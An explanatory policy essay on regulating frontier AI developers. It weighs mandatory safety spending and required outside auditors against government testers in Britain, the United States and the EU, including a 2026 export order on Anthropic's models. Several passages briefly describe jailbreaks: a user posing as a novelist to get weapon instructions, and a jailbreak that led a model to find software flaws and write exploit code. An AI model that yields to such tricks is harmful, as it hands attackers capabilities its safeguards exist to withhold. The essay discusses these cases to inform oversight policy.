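# Mandatory safety spending and required outside experts as alternatives to a government-staffed AI regulator

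## What regulators do and what could replace them

Mandatory safety spending and required outside experts are two ways to regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models without first staffing a large government agency. A spending rule requires each company to devote a fixed share of its revenue, research budget or computing power to safety work. An outside-expert rule requires each company to bring in specialists from universities, non-profit testing groups or audit firms to test its models or check its conduct. Advocates propose both as ways to work around a shortage of regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, money, access, knowledge and legal power a government needs to make and enforce rules.

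Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to the US government's "dearth of technical expertise" on advanced AI and warn that overly broad rules would draw its limited resources away from the most worrying systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the same shortage as one reason to build up a profession of private auditors, so that the public need not rely wholly on officials' expertise and speed. They see auditing as a complement to regulation that needs meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives for companies to meet them. The question is then which parts of a regulator's work private money or private experts could take over, and who would do the rest.

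### Four jobs

Scholars of regulation often divide a regulator's work into three parts. Scott writes in *Regulation in the Age of Governance* that any system of control needs a standard or goal, a way to monitor what is happening, and some action that brings behaviour back towards the goal. Scott takes this scheme from Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin. Their 2001 book, *The Government of Risk*, covers standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019).

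For AI, monitoring needs to be divided again, into obtaining information and interpreting it, because a government can do the first without being able to do the second. Brundage and colleagues point out that many details relevant to safety are confidential and technical. A state office could receive a company's full test results and have no staff who can tell whether they are reassuring.

A regulator has four jobs: setting the standard, getting information, judging it, and acting on the judgment. Suppose the worry is that an AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Setting the standard means deciding how much help is too much. Getting information means obtaining test results, the company's internal records, interviews with its staff, or access to the model. Judging means deciding whether the evidence shows that the model gives too much help, and whether the tests were good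 enough to support any conclusion. Acting means fining the company, delaying the release until its engineers fix the problem, or making it shut the model down.

One body need not do all four tasks. Scott calls the United States rather exceptional in how often it gives a single agency the power to make rules, monitor compliance and impose sanctions. In most countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, legislatures make the rules, a mixture of departments, specialist agencies and non-state bodies monitors compliance, and courts impose the penalties. Scott also cites research on the shortcomings of state agencies, in which monitoring was incomplete, regulators and companies read the same rule differently, and officials preferred negotiation to punishment. A fair comparison would therefore judge private arrangements against agencies as they work in practice.

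### Frontier developers and compute

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. State laws in the US identify such companies by their compute, the computing power a company uses to train, study and run its models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later rounds, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and New York's, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, use the same threshold.

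All three states place heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with its affiliates', passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models over the compute threshold, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer's home state or country doesn't matter if people in one of the three states can use its models.

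Training compute is a rough proxy for danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is becoming less reliable. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, instead of relying on the much bigger training run that many people had expected, and the model beat other leading models in mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many leading models in those subjects and almost certainly fell below the compute line. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law cover companies, for instance based on their yearly spending on AI research. The $500 million test partly does this, but it applies only to companies that already have a model over the compute line.

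They also list awkward questions about counting compute, such as whether to include compute used to generate artificial training data and how to count a training run that crashes and starts again. Anyone who wants to reserve a share of compute for safety will face the same questions, because the share has to be calculated from a total.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and audits

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company did what the law or its own safety plan requires.

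In the pathogen case, an evaluation tests whether the model helps an amateur. Researchers might give the model to one group of people without laboratory training and only a search engine to another, then compare how far each group gets in planning the work. An audit checks whether the company ran the tests it promised. The auditor would use the company's files to check whether the safety plan required that experiment before release, whether staff ran it on the version that customers received, and whether the managers who approved the release saw the result. A company can pass an audit with a dangerous model if it promised little and kept its promise, or fail with a harmless one because it skipped a test that would have found nothing.

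Red-teaming is testing in which specialists try to make a system fail or cause harm. In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, gave the example of a user who pretends to be writing a novel instead of asking a model directly how to build a weapon. Red-teamers try such tricks before release so that the company can fix the weaknesses they find.

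Brundage and colleagues define an audit more broadly, as both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against outside standards, with deep access to non-public information. They also grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technical means to audit at either of the top two levels. They write that most outside assessments today use only public information, and that when a company gives assessors access, it can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what they publish.

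### What each substitute covers

A spending floor legally requires a company to devote a minimum share of its revenue, profit or research budget to safety. A compute floor does the same for its computing power. A levy requires the company to pay into a fund that someone else spends.

A spending floor seems to do only part of one of the regulator's jobs, setting the standard. It fixes how much a company must spend on safety but not how safe the resulting model must be. A company could meet a high floor and still release a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen. The government learns how much the company spent and can act only if that amount is too low.

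The spending floor also requires someone to separate safety research, meant to make models less likely to cause harm, from capability research, meant to make them more powerful. Much research does both; training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it safer and easier to sell. An inspector sorting such projects would need much the same technical skill that the government was short of to begin with.

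The argument for a minimum level of safety spending is that a regulator's other jobs depend on things money buys. Nobody can judge whether a model helps an amateur without a decent test, and companies in a race may spend too little on designing one. A levy has a further advantage because the fund's managers could spend it on testers who do not answer to the company.

Requiring developers to use outside specialists covers more of a regulator's work than requiring safety spending does. These specialists are people or organizations, not employed by the developer, who evaluate its models or audit it, so they both gather information and judge it. The case for requiring them rests as much on companies' conflicts of interest as on the specialists' expertise. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that pursue speed and market position while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky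 to release, with safety teams under pressure to sign off early. Specialists who see inside several companies can also compare them, which no company can do for itself.

However, the specialist usually works to someone else's standard, and can report a danger but cannot order the company to act. Brundage and colleagues expect some pressure from the market as corporate buyers and insurers start to prefer audited developers. That seems plausible for faults that hurt the buyer, but a firm that rents a model to write software has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

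Two hybrids of public and private regulation give private bodies more of a regulator's work. An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government approves to assess AI developers or their models. A self-regulatory organisation is funded by its industry and supervised by a government agency. Its rules bind its members, so it can set standards and punish breaches as well as inspect.

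### US law in December 2026

Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers, and Congress has passed none. California adopted its law on 29 September 2025 and New York followed on 19 December, then amended its version in March 2026 to match California's closely (IAPP, *The new frontier*). Illinois became the third on 6 July 2026 and went beyond the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027 and the Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, who also notes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. California's 2026 laws on state-approved verification organisations are a separate scheme. The White House has a voluntary accord with the leading companies.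 The administration has also tried to override state AI laws, but only through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

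None of the three state laws sets a spending floor, and no AI law enacted elsewhere appears to do so. The closest equivalent is New York's fee, which charges large frontier developers a proportionate share of what it costs the state to administer the law. The Illinois act includes a similar charge. If an office cost $5 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a smaller share for larger companies. The fee is tied to the state's costs and pays for officials, so it funds a little regulatory capacity but no safety research.

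Those officials mostly receive documents. Large developers must publish a safety plan, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework, and a report with each new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, to a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. All three states therefore collect this information through bodies whose main work is something else.

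### Four questions

Schemes that look similar can distribute power very differently, depending on who pays, who chooses the tester, who sets the standard, and who can stop a release.

A tester who depends on fees from the company being tested has a reason to be lenient, even without intending to deceive anyone. Brundage and colleagues want testers to disclose their financial ties, and they want waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

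Who picks the tester is a separate question from who pays. If companies pay into a common pool and a public body assigns the tester, the money still comes from industry, but the tester does not depend on the company it tests to renew its contract. A company that picks its own tester can still choose a lenient one, even if a charity pays.

In all three states, the company writes the standard. The statutes define a catastrophic risk as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. But each company decides in its own framework what test result would count as a warning and what it would do next. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026) defends transparency rules of this sort as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster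 than detailed rules can follow.

Because New York and Illinois can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious company lawyer has reason to keep the framework's promises modest. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and criteria, which would move some of the standard-setting outside the company.

The power to stop a release matters because a fine comes after the event. In New York and Illinois, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that the heavier duties cover, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue. Neither law lets an official hold back a model because a test went badly, so a company that receives an alarming result from an outside tester decides for itself whether to go ahead. Tam notes that some bills in Congress would create ways to suspend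 or shut down dangerous systems.

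## Government testers in Britain, the United States and the European Union

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced AI models before release, but neither can block one from being released. The European Union's regulator can restrict a model or take it off the market, but it leaves much of the testing to the companies and outside evaluators. Mandatory safety spending and required outside experts would supplement or replace arrangements like these.

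### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the research task of building up evidence on the risks of advanced AI, informing policymaking and supplying technical tools for regulation. It is still a research body, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff test how much models help with cyberattacks, whether users can get round the safeguards against misuse, and whether models behave as their developers intend. It does two of a regulator's four jobs, getting information and judging it.

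A Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint in September 2026 reported that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025 and that its annual budget was about £66 million. In its research plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a four-year total of £240 million. This meant a small cut and then a flat budget until 2030, which DSIT described as enough to maintain current operations. The government changed course in October 2026, when it announced a further £120 million, equal to half the four-year total, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

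The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Many staff took a pay cut to join, according to the Mint column. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also note that the institute pays less than the private sector, count its hiring among its successes, and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, free testing software written by the institute's engineers.

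The British institute's weak point is that it relies on developers agreeing to show it unreleased models, which no British law obliges them to do. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had declined to submit a model earlier that month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute wrote in a published letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access to the model, Mythos 5.1.

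Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned 17 days after the request became public. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely. Asked how lasting the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A tester that works by invitation can lose access if the company or its home government withdraws it, and Britain has no major AI developer of its own to fall back on.

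The institute also cannot act on its findings, beyond telling the developer and British ministers. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, put AI safety at the centre of Britain's plans for its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and named checks by independent experts as one of four guardrails. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the companies were offered help with evaluation and given no new duty to accept it.

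### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and under President Trump the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By late November 2026 the Associated Press was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The AP story, carried by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, gives its budget as about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. That is 2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which the state laws' heavier duties begin to apply to a company.

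Like the British institute, the centre works through voluntary agreements. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced expanded ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepts that the centre's tests for security risks may be rigorous but doubts its independence, partly because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The tests also concentrate on national security, mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they leave out other public concerns such as privacy.

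Its leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials disliked his past work at Anthropic, which was in open conflict with the administration. The Commerce Department gave a milder account, reported in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), that it decided to go in another direction while Burns was still joining. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported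 that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, was to take over as acting director.

Between the two departures, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave the technical work of testing frontier models to other bodies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified set of tests of models' hacking ability within 60 days, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers of such models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation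 and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Commerce Secretary only has to be consulted. The order also states that it gives no authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements, as the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses.

Days later, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, relays reports in his Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* that the centre's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not even communicate with other agencies. Any such order cannot have remained fully in force throughout June, because Anthropic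 reported on 30 June that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards.

Several bills in Congress would enlarge the centre's role. The United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, currently has a small public testing body that cannot require developers to hand over a model.

### The Fable order

The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw a model from the market ten days after the order that disclaimed any licensing power. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it, mainly to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

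On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control law, which lets the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

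The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and used it to make Fable identify software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability.

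Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though others could run the same kind of comparison. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, pointed out in the government's favor that Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too risky to release publicly, so if users could easily strip the safeguards from Fable, the public would in effect have the riskier version. Whether the order was justified therefore depended on how bad this jailbreak was, and nobody had published a scale for measuring that. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that developers had no agreed standard for which findings to treat as urgent, and that governments had none for when to act.

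On 26 June the department let around 100 organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The company said researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In a letter to Anthropic seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Those commitments included working with the government on protocols for future models.

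The episode is good evidence that the US government can stop a frontier model quickly, but not that it can do so well. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the order cut off the NSA, which was using the latest Mythos, and left many specialists unsure what made these models uniquely risky. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House, said the department had "awkwardly" resorted to an export law, according to the Hungarian outlet Mandiner. The pre-release testing had gone as the voluntary system intended. Anthropic says that the US government, the British institute and several private organisations helped to attack Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. But the finding that prompted the order came from a company outside that process.

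Other developers had to guess what the government would allow. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Ball describes the result as a licensing system in which nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence, and predicts that every request to release a model will therefore be refused. That was too pessimistic in the case of Fable, which returned within three weeks. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

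Because government is short of expertise, companies are already drafting part of the missing standard, which officials may then use to judge them. Anthropic is working on a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easy the technique is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure.

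### The European Union's AI Office

The EU has the legal powers that the British and American testers lack. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American state threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

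The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them. The Commission has put the Office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists, administrators and policy specialists as well as technologists. Many of the staff work on other parts of the Act, so comparing the total with Britain's 100 or more technical staff would overstate the EU's capacity.

The Commission can first demand documents from a developer. If these do not settle whether the developer has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can require access to it, including the source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If the results raise a serious concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide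 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers over general-purpose models.

A developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold but does not need its approval to release the model. The office intervenes when it has reason to.

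In 2025 the European Commission sought 60 members for a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel advises the EU's AI Office on how to test models and which ones to classify as risky, and it can issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. An alert can start an official evaluation, which panel members may then carry out. Outside experts therefore have a formal role in the regulator's own procedure, but the Commission chooses them.

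The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 brings in a second group of outsiders. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own testing, and must send any reports they produce to the AI Office.

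The duty has two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, and the developer makes the initial comparison. It can also go ahead if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, since a shortage would otherwise block releases. But it lifts the duty where specialists are scarcest, and it relies on a search that the developer runs.

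The EU uses both a regulator and required outside experts. Evaluators hired by the developer do much of the early testing, and the AI Office can check their work with its own staff or with experts it has picked. It is hard to judge how well this works after only four months of enforcement.

### Whether governments can do the work

The case for relying on private money or private experts for these tasks rests on several claims about what governments can't do, and some of those claims could be true even if others are false.

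One argument for using outside experts is that governments can't pay for enough skilled staff. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. The American budget of $10 million supports this argument. If a skilled tester cost $250,000 a year with overheads, it would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

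Britain's experience considerably weakens the claim that governments can't pay enough to hire technical staff. It has hired more than 100 at below-market pay, some of them from the leading companies, on a budget that is tiny compared with the cost of building frontier models. The American centre looks more like the result of a decision to spend very little than proof that states can't hire. Private testers recruit from the same small pool, and METR, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, receives computing credits from the companies it works with. Public institutes are one of the places that train the people who could serve as required outside experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the British institute do this deliberately, by helping private firms become trusted testers that the national accreditation body could then certify. Low government pay is a stronger argument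 for new sources of money, such as a levy, or for an industry-funded body that could pay closer to market salaries.

In Britain and the United States, government testers see only what developers choose to show them, because no law gives them access to the models, the internal results or the staff who understand them. Private evaluators without legal backing are no better placed, and Hatheway notes that independent groups without a relationship with the companies often cannot get full access. The EU has legislated for access. Governments can also handle classified information about weapons, which private testers usually cannot.

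The objection about speed is harder to answer, because rules take years to write and developers release new models every few months. Ball expected that a safety standard written in June 2026 might be irrelevant by September, and pointed out that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, so each week of waiting is expensive. This is a real objection to a slow approval process, but it has less force against testing itself, where the dispute over the June order was about whether officials should get 14, 30 or 90 days. The EU's answer is to put the duties in a statute and the testing methods in a code that it can revise more easily. Private bodies have been no quicker to produce a standard. For example, the industry's scale for jailbreaks was still a proposal when the Fable affair ended.

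The events of 2026 most directly support the claim about political control. Within a few months, the US centre lost two directors and reportedly had to stop publishing, and a White House request interrupted another country's testing programme. Politicians can stop the work of officials who answer to them for reasons unrelated to its quality. Hatheway therefore wants a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits that would have their own computing power, receive both government and philanthropic funding, and publish their methods and results.

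But being private protects testers only partly. An administration that can ask companies to withhold models from a British agency can also ask them to withhold models from a university, and a government that approves private testers can approve lenient ones. The Mint column argues for a state tester, on the grounds that it has no commercial conflict of interest and offers a clearer path from a bad test result to enforcement. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended METR as an evaluator, and argues that companies should not have sole control over the choice. A public body with a fixed budget, a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss and a legal duty to publish would answer much of the objection to government testers. Neither the British nor the American institute has those protections.

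Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Energy Department official, worries that regulated companies can leave. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) responds to a proposal that officials should supervise AI developers as examiners supervise banks, with continuous access and confidential disclosure. Koonin argues that supervision works on banks because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which no other country can supply. An AI company that disliked its supervisors, he says, could move abroad, spread its work across several countries, or publish its models for anyone to run. He adds that no national supervisor could reach the thousands of developers elsewhere who use published methods and rented computers.

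The Fable order suggests that the largest developers are more captive than this. Anthropic publicly disagreed but complied within hours, and it would still have needed American customers and data centres if it had moved abroad. Governments can withhold market access somewhat as they can withhold a bank's charter, and European law relies on this. Koonin's point holds better for foreign competitors and for models that a developer has already published, since nobody can recall those. According to Nextgov, by the time Fable returned, Chinese open models were beginning to show hacking abilities similar to those of the big American laboratories' models.

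A company that would move abroad to escape government examiners could equally move to escape a spending floor or a required auditor. Koonin's own recommendations still give government a large role. Developers operating in the United States would have to record their models' capabilities, test findings and incidents, and a designated government body could read the records and require fixes. He warns that such duties can turn into "compliance theater". Avoiding that would take officials who can tell a serious test from one done for show.

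Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, argued in a podcast that companies should have to convince a regulator that an AI system is safe before selling it, as drug companies must convince the Food and Drug Administration. He called this "the very least we should have for AI". Financial Express reports his estimate that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. The drug model would help a government short of money because the company pays for the trials and the state judges the results, so the public budget has to cover expert reviewers but not the experiments. In effect, it is a safety spending requirement without a fixed percentage, because the company spends whatever it takes to persuade the regulator.

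Koonin thinks that formal tests as a condition of release are unlikely to work. A drug has a known composition and a mechanism that scientists can test, whereas a general-purpose model has an enormous range of uses and the technology changes quickly. In the Fable dispute, Anthropic maintained that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general rule, halt new releases by every developer. Before a drug-style regulator could start work, someone would have to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. Hinton's proposal leaves that decision to lawmakers and regulators, and it would put the heaviest demands on the staff that governments are said to lack.

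In *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) propose dividing the tasks between public and private bodies. They compared nine auditing regimes in other industries to see which conditions had favoured public or private auditors. They concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in the safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model's inner workings, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are costly to verify. A private market under public oversight could more efficiently handle governance and security checks on companies, along with tests that only involve putting questions to the finished model.

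Governments would still have to pay for substantial capacity of their own. That capacity should grow with the industry's risk, size and concentration, and in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States it might take hundreds of employees, as it does in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Britain's institute is within reach of that scale, but the American centre, with $10 million, is not.

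## Proposals to reserve a third of AI research budgets for safety

A government could tell AI companies how much of their own money to spend on safety, instead of raising money for public testers. The best-known suggestion, a third of AI research budgets, comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short paper by 25 researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A first version appeared in October 2023 as *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* and already included the proposal, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *Science* published the revised version on 20 May 2024, and the University of Oxford (2024) publicised it ahead of an AI safety summit.

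### What the paper asks for

Bengio and colleagues "call on major tech companies and public funders" to put at least one-third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety and ethical use. None of the laws they recommend would require this, though they expect legal liability for foreseeable harm to give companies a reason to invest in safety. They describe a third as comparable to what these organisations spend on AI capabilities, but a company that put the other two-thirds into capabilities would be spending twice as much on them as on safety.

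The proposed third would cover research on how models work internally, on tests for dangerous capabilities and on stopping models from producing false but convincing answers. It would also cover reducing bias and building defences against AI-enabled attacks. A company could therefore reach a third while spending much less than that on catastrophic risks.

The paper proposes this spending in addition to a regulator. Bengio and colleagues want national institutions with strong technical expertise, the power to act quickly, and far more money and talent than current plans would give them. Governments would make developers register frontier models and report incidents, and would give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. Governments could also license the most capable systems and halt their development.

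Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly learn to evaluate models themselves, so they would put the burden of proof on developers, as Hinton's drug-style approval would. A developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that its plans keep risks within limits set by the government. The extra research money would mainly improve the tests and safeguards that everyone else relies on.

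### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, three months before the first version of the paper, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was setting up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20%. Managers reviewed computing budgets every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so the account is one-sided, but Leike had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for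 compute".

Exactly what OpenAI had promised is also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the last. OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could also have counted other teams' work.

Because the promise covered only computing power "secured to date," it also shrank as a share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 21,000 chips, or 1.2% of the 2025 total. The promise may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received in July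 2023, which would raise the number. A legal minimum would shrink in the same way unless it applied to current computing power.

### A duty that depends on the model

Bengio and colleagues also want policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and a spending rule could work this way. For example, it could require a developer to spend 5% of a model's training cost on security audits once tests show that the model can copy itself to other computers. That would be $50 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

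This duty would be easier to check than a share for research, because an outside audit firm sends an invoice. The trigger is the weak point, because a developer would save $50 million if its tests missed the ability, and Bengio and colleagues warn that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. The government would need someone else to run the test, or at least check it. The right amount might also have little to do with training cost, since a cheap model that can copy itself may need as much protection as an expensive one.

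### What companies spend now

In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, Hinton said that companies should devote "like a third" of their computing power to safety research. CBS asked the AI labs mentioned in its report what share they devoted to it, and none gave a number. In April 2026 Hinton guessed that "maybe one percent" of work on AI went into making it safer, according to AFP's report in Malay Mail (2026). His guess covered the whole field, so it is weak evidence of any one company's budget.

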